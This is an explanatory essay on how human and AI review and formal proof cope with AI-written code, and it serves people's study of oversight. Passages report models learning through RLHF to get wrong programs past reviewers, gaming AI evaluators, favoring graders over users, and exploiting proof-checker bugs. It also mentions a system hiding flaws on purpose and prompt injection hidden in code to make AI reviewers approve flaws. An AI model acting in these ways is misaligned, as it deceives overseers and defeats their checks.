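AI systems write code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for unlimited use of coding agents, which are AI systems that can read, write and test code on their own. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

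### More code than reviewers can read

The developers had nearly reached the target after ten months. By then AI wrote about 90 percent of the pull requests, and the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had about doubled. The median size of a change had also increased, from 35 lines to 61.

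The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Because the total number of pull requests grew, the table shows both as counts, starting from a total of 100 in early 2025.

| Human review | Early 2025, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
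| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many had no human review. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

Some reviewers who approved changes without commenting may have read every line and found nothing wrong. In other cases, an AI reviewer may already have raised the problems. AI reviewers covered about 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent. But if people had read the additional changes as closely as the earlier ones, they would probably have commented on more of them.

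### Why few reverts don't mean few subtle defects

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review had let many more obvious defects through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that they can't rule out slower damage.

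People revert a change only after they notice something wrong with it, and with a subtle defect that usually takes far longer than two weeks. The vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted 1,501 days on average. On their exponential curve, the share that people find within 14 days is

$$1 - e^{-14/1501} \approx 0.9 \text{ percent}$$

Suppose AI had doubled the share of changes with such a flaw from 2 to 4 percent. Only about 0.9 percent of the additional flaws would have come to light within two weeks, or roughly two for every 10,000 changes. In the company's data, the gap between bug fixes and new features after AI-written changes was 0.3 percentage points after one week and 0.6 after two, and the researchers couldn't distinguish either from chance. They therefore could not have detected an effect of two in 10,000, which is more than ten times smaller.

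The measure also counts only fixes by whoever wrote the original change, although a colleague may well make the repair. The researchers estimate that AI use did increase each developer's bug fixes, by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The company's records don't show whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

### Human and AI authors in the same projects

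Reviewers at this company don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. AI-written changes were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The growing volume of code therefore explains the decline in review better than excessive trust in AI does.

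Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests from the same GitHub projects.

| | 9,616 by AI | 5,574 by people |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests: a person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests: only people reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
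| Reviewed pull requests: people and AI reviewed | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Reviewed pull requests: only AI reviewed | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Human comments: instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often but did different things. In a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes, they told an agent what to do, such as fix a failed formatting check. Someone who writes such a comment may have read the code closely, or may only have seen that an automatic check had failed. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much human scrutiny AI-written code gets.

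The 30 percent figure, however, is probably too low. Duma and colleagues had to count any pull request without comments as unreviewed, but half of all pull requests at the company had an approval without a comment. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

### What people look for in an AI-written fix

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose between AI-written fixes for security flaws. The participants were 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, with two fixes for each, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chose the fix they thought was better and explained why, but didn't know that AI was involved.

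The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two fixes and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Participants switched in 17.2 percent of cases when told that their choice came from AI, and in 6.5 percent when told that it came from a person. The whole difference came from the students. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each condition, but there were too few professionals to rule out a modest bias.

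This experiment gives no catch rate, because the researchers had checked that every fix worked, but it does show what people pay attention to. When asked what had influenced them, 86 percent rated readability highly and 82 percent rated the comments in the code highly. AI systems readily produce tidy code with helpful comments, but the code that contained Heartbleed also had these qualities, so reviewers who take them as signs of quality will be reassured by some defective code.

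The professionals mentioned security in 27 percent of their explanations, compared with 49 percent for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted, since everyone knew that both fixes passed the relevant tests. Much AI-written code also reaches reviewers after passing its tests. If that leads experienced reviewers to concentrate on style, they'll be less likely to notice the defects the tests missed.

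*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment on whether developers who use AI are more likely to submit a fix that passes the tests they can see but leaves the vulnerability in place. The experiment will involve 60 freelance developers and use hidden security tests. So far the researchers have run a pilot with eight doctoral students and GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. Of the nine working fixes that students made by hand, two were insecure, while none of the eight made with AI help was. The researchers had expected the opposite, but a difference of two cases is very weak evidence.

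### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

People still reject a lot of AI-written code for reasons that automated tests don't detect. The best evidence comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems from open-source projects, with tests to check the solutions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have refused to merge about half of those that passed the tests.

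Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* describes how the researchers therefore mixed in human-written changes known to be good. The figure of about half remained after they adjusted for this inconsistency.

These maintainers rejected some changes that looked correct and passed their tests, but the result doesn't measure how often they catch subtle defects. A maintainer can reject a change because it is badly organized, and nobody knows how many defects were in the changes they would have accepted. They were also taking part in a study, without the pressure of a growing queue of changes to review.

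The results are already somewhat dated because the coding agents were from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human developers, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism. METR doesn't treat the refusals as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. As agents improve, maintainers will probably find fewer reasons to refuse their changes, and the remaining defects may be the hardest to see.

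### AI as the reviewer's aid

If AI produces more code than people can review, it may be able to help them review it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, published by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI in June 2024, describes a model trained to criticise code. For its training, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them as a reviewer would. When the code contained mistakes that ChatGPT itself had made, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a human reviewer's in 63 percent of cases. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

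AI reviewers have since become ordinary commercial products. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found 16 of them in use in 300 active open-source projects. The researchers analysed 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code, from 2022 to November 2025, and compared what people and AI contributed.

Over 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions. When they reviewed code written by other people, 31 percent of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. For AI-written code, the figure was 17 percent. Such questions can expose a misunderstanding that isn't visible in any single line, so human review may lose some of its value when the author is an AI.

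Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code to a comment, and the code's author can adopt it directly. Authors adopted 56.5 percent of people's suggestions and 16.6 percent of the AI reviewers', but the AI reviewers made far more suggestions.

| Suggested code changes | Made | Share adopted | Number adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, by people | 25,673 | 56.5% | about 14,500 |
| All, by AI | 88,011 | 16.6% | about 14,600 |
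| For defects, by people | 616 | 53.7% | about 330 |
| For defects, by AI | 33,019 | 16.7% | about 5,500 |

People and AI reviewers contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions overall, but the AI reviewers contributed about 17 times as many adopted suggestions about defects. People often describe a defect in words and leave the repair to the code's author, so the AI reviewers did not necessarily find 17 times as many defects. Still, someone who saw only the adoption rates would underestimate how useful the AI reviewers were.

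Some of the unadopted suggestions still had value. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had received a reply. In 28.7 percent of these, the suggested code was wrong, and in another 24 percent the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. At least 85 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply, so people may have ignored some correct warnings. The records end in November 2025, before the improvement in AI reports that curl's developers noticed in the spring of 2026.

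In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. They found that projects merged 45.2 percent of the pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4 percent of those that only people had commented on. This is weak evidence about the quality of the reviews, because a pull request that interests no maintainer is likely to attract comments only from automated tools and to be abandoned however good those comments are. Also, several of the reviewers they counted as AI were security scanners.

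### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong changes

A more direct test is to give AI reviewers changes that are known to be wrong, as in the experiments with planted defects. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, did this in November 2026 with three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models and 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to a stricter set of tests and a further check of the results.

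Each model reviewed every change three times, at low, medium and high effort settings. It could read the whole program and run its own tests but had no internet access.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct changes rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

At high effort, Opus caught 30 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. Each review took less than a minute and cost about 12 cents. Its catch rate of 55 percent is close to the 60 percent for NASA's professionals reading code, but the two can't be compared directly, because tests had already missed the Django defects and no people reviewed the same 90 changes.

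Review by Opus at high effort is useful but far from sufficient. Shen's team found that about one in six AI-written changes to Django pass the usual tests but fail the stricter ones. If a project received changes like these and accepted only those Opus approved at high effort, 8.8 percent of the accepted changes would be wrong, compared with 16.7 percent if it accepted them all.

The true catch rate may be higher, because some of the "wrong" changes may have been acceptable. Other researchers had derived the stricter tests from the official fixes, and the tests sometimes check for behavior not requested in the original problem report. Shen's team had Opus, one of the models under test, compare the tests with the reports. Opus flagged 32 of the 55 wrong changes as possibly failing for this reason, and found only six where the report clearly required the missing behavior. All three models did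 best when the requirement was clear.

Shen and colleagues also found that Opus, the AI reviewer, accepted 71 percent of the wrong changes when it seemed to rely on remembering the official fix, compared with 46 percent in other reviews. Django is public, so Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes during training. Harder problems may explain part of the gap, but a reviewer that recognises the general shape of the right answer may also check the details less carefully, as people sometimes do with familiar code.

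### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus argued in June 2026 that projects should stop requiring a person to approve every change. He proposes that an AI reviewer, independent of the coding agent, check each change before a project merges it. People would step in when the AI reviewer was uncertain or the change was especially risky. He considers human approval a waste for most bug fixes, small features and routine updates, but would keep it for new kinds of architecture and for regulated software in which a named person has to take responsibility.

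He gives three main reasons. First, AI can do everything review is meant to do, including finding defects and explaining the code to colleagues. Second, human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, because thorough checking takes too much effort. Third, human review can't keep up with the volume of code, so it becomes a bottleneck and then a formality.

The evidence best supports the third reason. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its pull requests mainly by shifting review to AI, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically. The second reason is partly right, because many approvals there came without a comment. But "no genuine assurance" is too strong for review by maintainers who rejected about half of the changes that had passed their tests.

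The first reason is harder to accept. As evidence of what AI can do, Monperrus cites agents that solve more than 80 percent of the SWE-bench problems. That figure counts solutions that pass the tests, a standard METR's maintainers found inadequate. By Shen's count, 18.6 percent of the passing solutions fail the stricter tests. Solving a problem also differs from noticing that somebody else's solution is subtly wrong, and the Claude models did only moderately well at noticing such errors.

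Monperrus may also overstate how much time human review takes. He writes that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on it, and cites the study of Google. But the median developer there spent 2.6 hours a week, which is 6.5 percent of a 40-hour week.

The most serious objection, which Monperrus himself discusses, is that an AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots. If a model writes a mistake because it doesn't recognise it as one, a reviewer based on the same model is likely to approve it.

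AI products already often review code that they wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI had also reviewed. In 208,145 of them, or 84 percent, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The product doesn't reliably identify the underlying model, since one product can run several models and different products can run the same one. Nobody has measured how often the model was the same, or how many more defects escape when it is.

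To reduce missed defects in general, Monperrus suggests requiring several independent AI reviewers to all approve a change before it goes through. As with human reviewers, how much this helps depends on how independent they are. If three reviewers each accept 45 percent of wrong changes, as Opus did at high effort, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept only about 9 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will still accept 45 percent.

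Copies of one model seem to share nearly all their blind spots. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 of its reviews, it reached the same verdict every time. Different models from the same company can share blind spots too. The researchers later took three changes that a programming error had kept out of the main experiment and gave each to all three models at all three levels of effort. Two of the changes were wrong, and all 18 reviews of those two approved them. If the nine verdicts on a wrong change were independent, all nine would be approvals less than 1 percent of the time. Two changes are a tiny sample, but they show that adding similar reviewers may not help.

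For security flaws, Monperrus recommends AI reviewers that specialise in security. This is sensible because one human specialist can add more to a review than five ordinary reviewers can. Models from different companies may also share fewer blind spots, although they learn from much of the same public code. People have blind spots too, and all 69 of Dunsmore's students missed the same defect. But a person probably shares fewer blind spots with an AI reviewer than another AI does, so even a person who catches few defects may find some that several AI reviewers have missed.

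AI reviewers also have a weakness that human reviewers don't. An attacker can hide instructions to the AI in a comment or other text in the code, telling it to overlook a flaw or approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

His safeguard of calling in a person when an AI reviewer is uncertain doesn't solve shared blind spots, because a reviewer that has noticed nothing wrong has no reason to be uncertain. A project that adopted his plan could have people closely read a random sample of the approved changes. These people would also miss many subtle defects, but any they found would be ones the AI reviewers had approved with confidence, and the project could then look for the same mistake in the rest of its code.

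## What this implies for overseeing software written by a more capable system

At the company whose developers doubled their output, AI wrote about 90 percent of the pull requests by April 2026. If AI systems become better programmers than their reviewers, people will be approving code they could not have written themselves. The argument for worrying about this has three steps:

1. Reviewers miss many subtle defects in code that their peers write.
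2. A more capable author writes more code, and its code is harder to follow.
3. Human approval is therefore weak evidence that such code is safe.

Strong evidence supports the claim about peers. NASA's professionals missed about 40 percent of the faults in a few pages of code, and the vulnerabilities that get past reviewers often stay in the code for years.

More capable authors write more code, but it isn't necessarily harder to follow. A good programmer often finds a simpler solution than a mediocre one, and an AI system can explain its code or rewrite it in smaller pieces if a reviewer asks. If the code does become hard to follow, the more likely reasons are that people give capable systems harder tasks and that the systems use facts the reviewers don't know. Tidier code would not have helped Dunsmore's students with the defect that depended on a subtle feature of Java's library.

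A more capable author may also make fewer mistakes, which the argument leaves out. So far, the security of AI-written code has improved slowly. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year, during which the share of AI-written code passing its security tests stayed at 56 percent. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead. These pass rates are weak evidence about subtle defects, which the tests may also miss.

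### What an approval is worth

Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes and 20 of them are seriously flawed. With $N$ changes, a share $f$ of them flawed, and a catch rate of $c$, the number of flawed changes that reviewers approve is

$$N \times f \times (1-c)$$

| Catch rate | Flawed changes approved, out of 1,000 | Flawed changes approved, out of 10,000 | Flawed share of all approved changes |
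|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 18 | 180 | 1.8% |

If reviewers catch 50 percent of 20 flawed changes, 10 get through. If the catch rate then drops to 10 percent and the number of flawed changes grows tenfold, 180 get through.

The last column shows how much an approval tells anyone about a single change. With a catch rate of 50 percent, approval halves the chance that the change is flawed. With a catch rate of 10 percent, it hardly alters it. These figures assume that reviewers never reject a sound change. If they reject a share $a$ of the sound changes, then

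$$\text{odds of a flaw after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-c}{1-a}$$

Reviewers who reject 10 percent of the flawed changes and 10 percent of the sound ones do no better than chance, so their approval is no evidence that a change is sound.

A more capable author could make up for weaker review by making fewer mistakes. With 10,000 changes and a catch rate of 10 percent, the number of escaped flaws would return to ten if only 1.1 in every 1,000 changes were flawed. The author would have to make serious mistakes 18 times less often than before, which is conceivable for honest mistakes. But if a system hid flaws on purpose, its skill would make matters worse, and reviewers' record with honest mistakes would not reliably predict how many hidden flaws they would catch.

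Code review can provide a useful warning even when it catches few flaws. If reviewers have an independent 10 percent chance of catching each of the 20 flaws, they have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one, and can then search the rest of the code for the same mistake. But if two of the flaws are obvious and the other 18 are nearly invisible, the average catch rate may still be 10 percent, and reviewers may learn nothing about the others from catching the obvious two.

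### Training on reviewers' approval

The way developers train an AI system can also lower the share of defects that reviewers catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. A wrong program that reviewers approve earns the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct, 200 have errors that reviewers notice, and 200 have errors they miss. Reviewers approve 800 programs, a quarter of them wrong. Now suppose that training replaces half of the noticeably wrong programs with correct ones and the other half with programs whose errors reviewers miss. The model has improved, because 700 of its programs are now correct. But reviewers now catch none of the wrong programs, down from half, and they approve all 1,000 programs, 30 percent of which are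 wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with a small model that solved programming puzzles. They had too few human ratings to train on. Reviewers in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever a program passed its puzzle's two simplest tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

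| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts by the reviewers | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Reviewers caught about 52 percent of wrong programs, down from about 70 percent, although they spent slightly more time on each one. They approved more programs overall, but the share of correct programs barely rose. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so reviewers relied more on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed.

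Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the original paper's setup may have caused much of the effect that paper reported. In a companion experiment, the model answered questions about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that over 85 percent of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave a newer model the full stories, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign that it was exploiting the reward.

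The programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. The software cut off about a third of the puzzles and limited the length of the solutions, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment or repeat the study with human reviewers. They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is in normal training.

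This criticism weakens the numbers more than it weakens the lesson for code review. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will probably produce programs that pass easy tests, and reviewers who rely on such tests will accept them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it produced more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people far less often.

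Later studies found similar behavior when the reward didn't come from a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model using an AI evaluator's verdicts on its answers as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Mixing in problems with known answers prevented the collapse, even when they were only 1 percent of the total.

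Stricter reviewers may not make oversight of a more capable system more reliable. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models argued for convictions in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and training rewarded them only for how far they shifted the listener's belief. They came to use more false information and misrepresentation, especially when the listener was hard to persuade. Programming is a different task, but a system that writes code can also influence a reviewer's judgment without improving the code.

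A model may also learn a general tendency to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used 14 coding evaluations to compare four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of training. Later versions increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of the user or OpenAI's leadership when these conflicted. If a system behaves this way, good results under review are weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading.

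Developers can reduce the problem by basing some of the reward on checks much deeper than ordinary review, such as a full audit of a random sample of the code. The result with 1 percent of known answers suggests that a small sample might be enough, although an audit also misses flaws and so isn't equivalent to a known answer.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

Many people think oversight can work because judging work takes less skill than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

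The website example shows that people can check some properties of software more easily than others. A visitor can see that the pages load, but not whether a stranger can read the server's memory, which Heartbleed allowed on websites that otherwise worked normally.

Optimists in AI safety argue that engineers and scientists constantly judge work they couldn't have done themselves, and that a reviewer who can run a program, question its author and demand good tests has far more evidence than someone who only reads the code. Pessimists answer that people remember the easy cases, because they prefer to delegate tasks whose results are easy to judge and so have experience with those tasks. They add that in other fields, a person needs expertise just to know which questions to ask.

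There are even problems for which checking is harder in principle. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. This short loop is an example of the difficulty:

```python
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The loop halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and stops at 1. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that the loop stops for every positive whole number. In the summer of 2026, it was still one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

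A reviewer can avoid that problem by sending the code back and asking for a version that gives up after 10,000 steps, which obviously stops. In general, people who oversee a capable system can refuse anything they don't understand and require the system to write code that is easy to check. This is a good answer to the theoretical objection and a sensible rule for projects.

But the rule helps only if the reviewer notices that something is hard to understand. The function that calculated a membership's renewal date was three clear lines, and few reviewers would have sent it back for being confusing.

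Much of the disagreement comes from using "checking" for two different tasks. A person can confirm that a program has a flaw by finding one input that makes it fail, but to confirm that it has none, they have to be right about every possible input. Optimists are right that confirming a flaw is usually easier than writing the program, while the pessimists' examples mostly concern programs that must have no flaws.

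How much a missed defect matters depends on the damage it can do. A company that sells video games can fix most of its mistakes later, so a reasonable chance of catching each one may be enough. Pessimists worry about systems so capable that people might not recover from one serious failure. For software that keeps such a system contained, catching 50 percent or even 95 percent of defects would be a poor safeguard.

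### Finding a flaw and understanding it

A reviewer may fail to notice a flaw, or may not understand why it matters even when someone points to the line. Past failures of code review have mostly been of the first kind. Heartbleed's missing check takes a few minutes to explain, and when AI systems reported old flaws, people could usually confirm them soon after seeing the reports.

According to *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, people will struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large program that an AI wrote. But if another AI points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

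A better search for defects can therefore make up for much of what human reviewers miss. If they miss 18 of the 20 flawed changes and an AI reviewer then finds 70 percent of those, about five are left. The AI reviewer must find flaws that the author's own checks missed, which is less likely if both are copies of the same model.

Better search would not help if people couldn't understand a flaw even after someone showed it to them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a flaw that is nearly this hard to understand. An AI rewrites an encryption library so that its running time depends slightly on the secret key, and an attacker who measures the time can learn something about the key. A reviewer who had never heard of such attacks could study the faulty line and see nothing wrong with it.

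A person can test a claim about software without following the reasoning behind it. If somebody recovers a program's secret key by measuring its running times, even a reviewer who couldn't follow the explanation will accept that the program has a flaw. This is a big advantage over fields such as economic policy, where an expert can't settle an argument with such a test.

People may dismiss reports of flaws beyond their understanding as false alarms, so the lack of famous examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. But understanding is a matter of degree, so researchers could measure how long experts need to confirm the flaws that AI systems report. If the typical time rose from an hour to a hundred hours as the systems improved, people would have some warning that they were losing the ability to check the reports.

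People can check an AI reviewer's report that a particular line is wrong, but when the reviewer reports nothing, they can't tell from that alone whether the code is sound or the reviewer missed a flaw. This problem remains even if people can understand every report.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification could fill that gap. People or AI systems write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do, and a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks each step of the proof and rejects any that are invalid, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

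A specification for the renewal-date function might be: "For every valid joining date, the function returns a valid date in the following year." Nobody could prove this for the original function, because it fails on 29 February 2028, a valid joining date. Anyone who attempted the proof would discover the defect. But a function that always returned 31 December of the following year would meet the specification. The specification also leaves open when leap-day members should renew, which a person has to decide.

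For decades, writing such proofs took experts so long that few projects could afford them. De Moura argues that AI removes this obstacle, and that code review and testing can't keep up with AI-written code anyway. His main example is zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. AI agents wrote a new version of it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, and proved that

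$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, \ell)) = x$$

for any data $x$ smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$. A tester can try millions of files, but the theorem covers all of them. It still doesn't guarantee everything a user wants. Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that the proofs show the programs make no memory errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes. It also says that software produced the specifications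 from the libraries' existing fuzzing tests, and that the work exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs are about 180 million lines long. At Fagan's pace, an inspection team would need almost 700 years of full-time work to read them. People don't need to read them because a machine checks them, which is the main reason proof suits authors who write more than people can read.

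A proof that a program makes no memory errors would have ruled out Heartbleed, but not OpenVPN's inverted check or the negative number of vacation days, which were not memory errors. Most of the vulnerabilities that curl's developers confirmed in 2026 also violated rules other than memory safety, and someone would have had to state those rules before anyone could prove that the code followed them.

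### Where proved programs still fail

In April 2026 a programmer tested the new version of zlib by having Claude attack it over a weekend. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how he first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs. After more than 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, which is an excellent result for software that reads compressed files from strangers.

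Claude found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part that opens archive files, which had no proofs. It read a size from the file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking that the size was plausible, so a tiny file could crash the program. Like Heartbleed, the bug came from trusting a length supplied by an outsider. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The proofs depended on the runtime working correctly.

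The same article describes a similar result from 2011, when Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions and comes with a machine-checked proof. They found no bugs in the optimisation steps that the proof covered, but found some in an early stage that it didn't. In both cases the proofs worked, and the remaining errors were in the parts that people had left out of them.

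The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain Ethereum, lists several things that people still have to trust in one of its verification projects, including the processor's specification and the tools that translate code into a form Lean can reason about. A separate part of Lean translates what people write into the form that the checker reads. A bug in that translation couldn't make the checker accept a contradiction, but it could lead to a valid proof of something other than the intended statement.

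### Errors in the proof checker

The checker is also software and can have defects. Lean's checker is a small core program called the "kernel". In July 2026, a researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found an error in the kernel through which a malicious program could get any theorem accepted, according to the project's release notes (Lean, 2026). In February, de Moura had written that "a proof cannot be gamed" and that people could audit the kernel completely.

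Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. The proof was false. It exploited another error in Lean's kernel and, according to Lean, an unrelated error in Nanoda. De Moura commented that this would keep happening because AIs are very good at exploiting such errors.

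An independent second checker is still worth having, because both checkers are very unlikely to wrongly accept the same honest mistake in a proof. It gives less protection against an author who looks for errors in each checker. As with other training on approval, a system that developers reward whenever a checker accepts its proof has a reason to find the checker's mistakes.

A false proof can pass Lean's checks without an error in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines that appeared to prove the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years. Lean's mathematical definition of one text-handling function disagreed with the compiled version that ran, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. But Lean lists the assumptions behind each proof, and the list showed that this one relied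 on the compiler, so a careful reader could have seen that something was unusual.

These errors are a good reason for caution, but proof still has an advantage over human review. Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz error within days of the false proof's publication, and anyone could run the corrected checker on their old proofs. Nobody can fix a flaw in human attention in the same way and then automatically repeat past code reviews.

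### Reading the specification

If a machine checks the proof, people still have to decide whether the specification says what they want. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) proposes a ten-step procedure for Dafny, another language with built-in verification. Claude Code writes the specification, the program and the proof, while a person reviews what it is trying to prove and redirects the work when needed. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI writes the proofs. They agree that the method is very good at finding bugs. In one case they describe, a few short prompts led to 16 pull requests with fixes. But a successful proof establishes only that a model of the program meets a stated requirement, and either the model or the requirement can be wrong.

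Reading a specification is a form of review, so it can fail for the same reasons as reading code. Omissions are the most worrying problem, because a missing requirement is as hard to notice as a missing check. A reviewer who didn't consider that a user might buy a negative number of vacation days when reading the code may not consider it when reading the specification.

Specifications can be much shorter than the program, though, so a team can read them as slowly as Fagan recommended, with several specialists. A general rule can also cover cases that nobody thought of. For example, the rule "the price is never negative" would have exposed the vacation flaw. De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast, complicated one. People then read only the simple program, and a proof shows that the two always give the same result.

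Existing standards can help too. The heartbeat standard that Seggelmann co-wrote already required receivers to discard messages with a false length. If OpenSSL's developers had needed to prove that their code obeyed the standard, they could not have completed the proof without adding the missing length check.

Many programs have no such standard, and some may never have one. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, accepts proof as one useful safety measure but argues that ordinary software won't replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People can state exactly what a compression library should do, but they can't yet define good advice from an AI assistant as exactly, so a proof about the code that runs the assistant would leave the quality of its advice unchecked.
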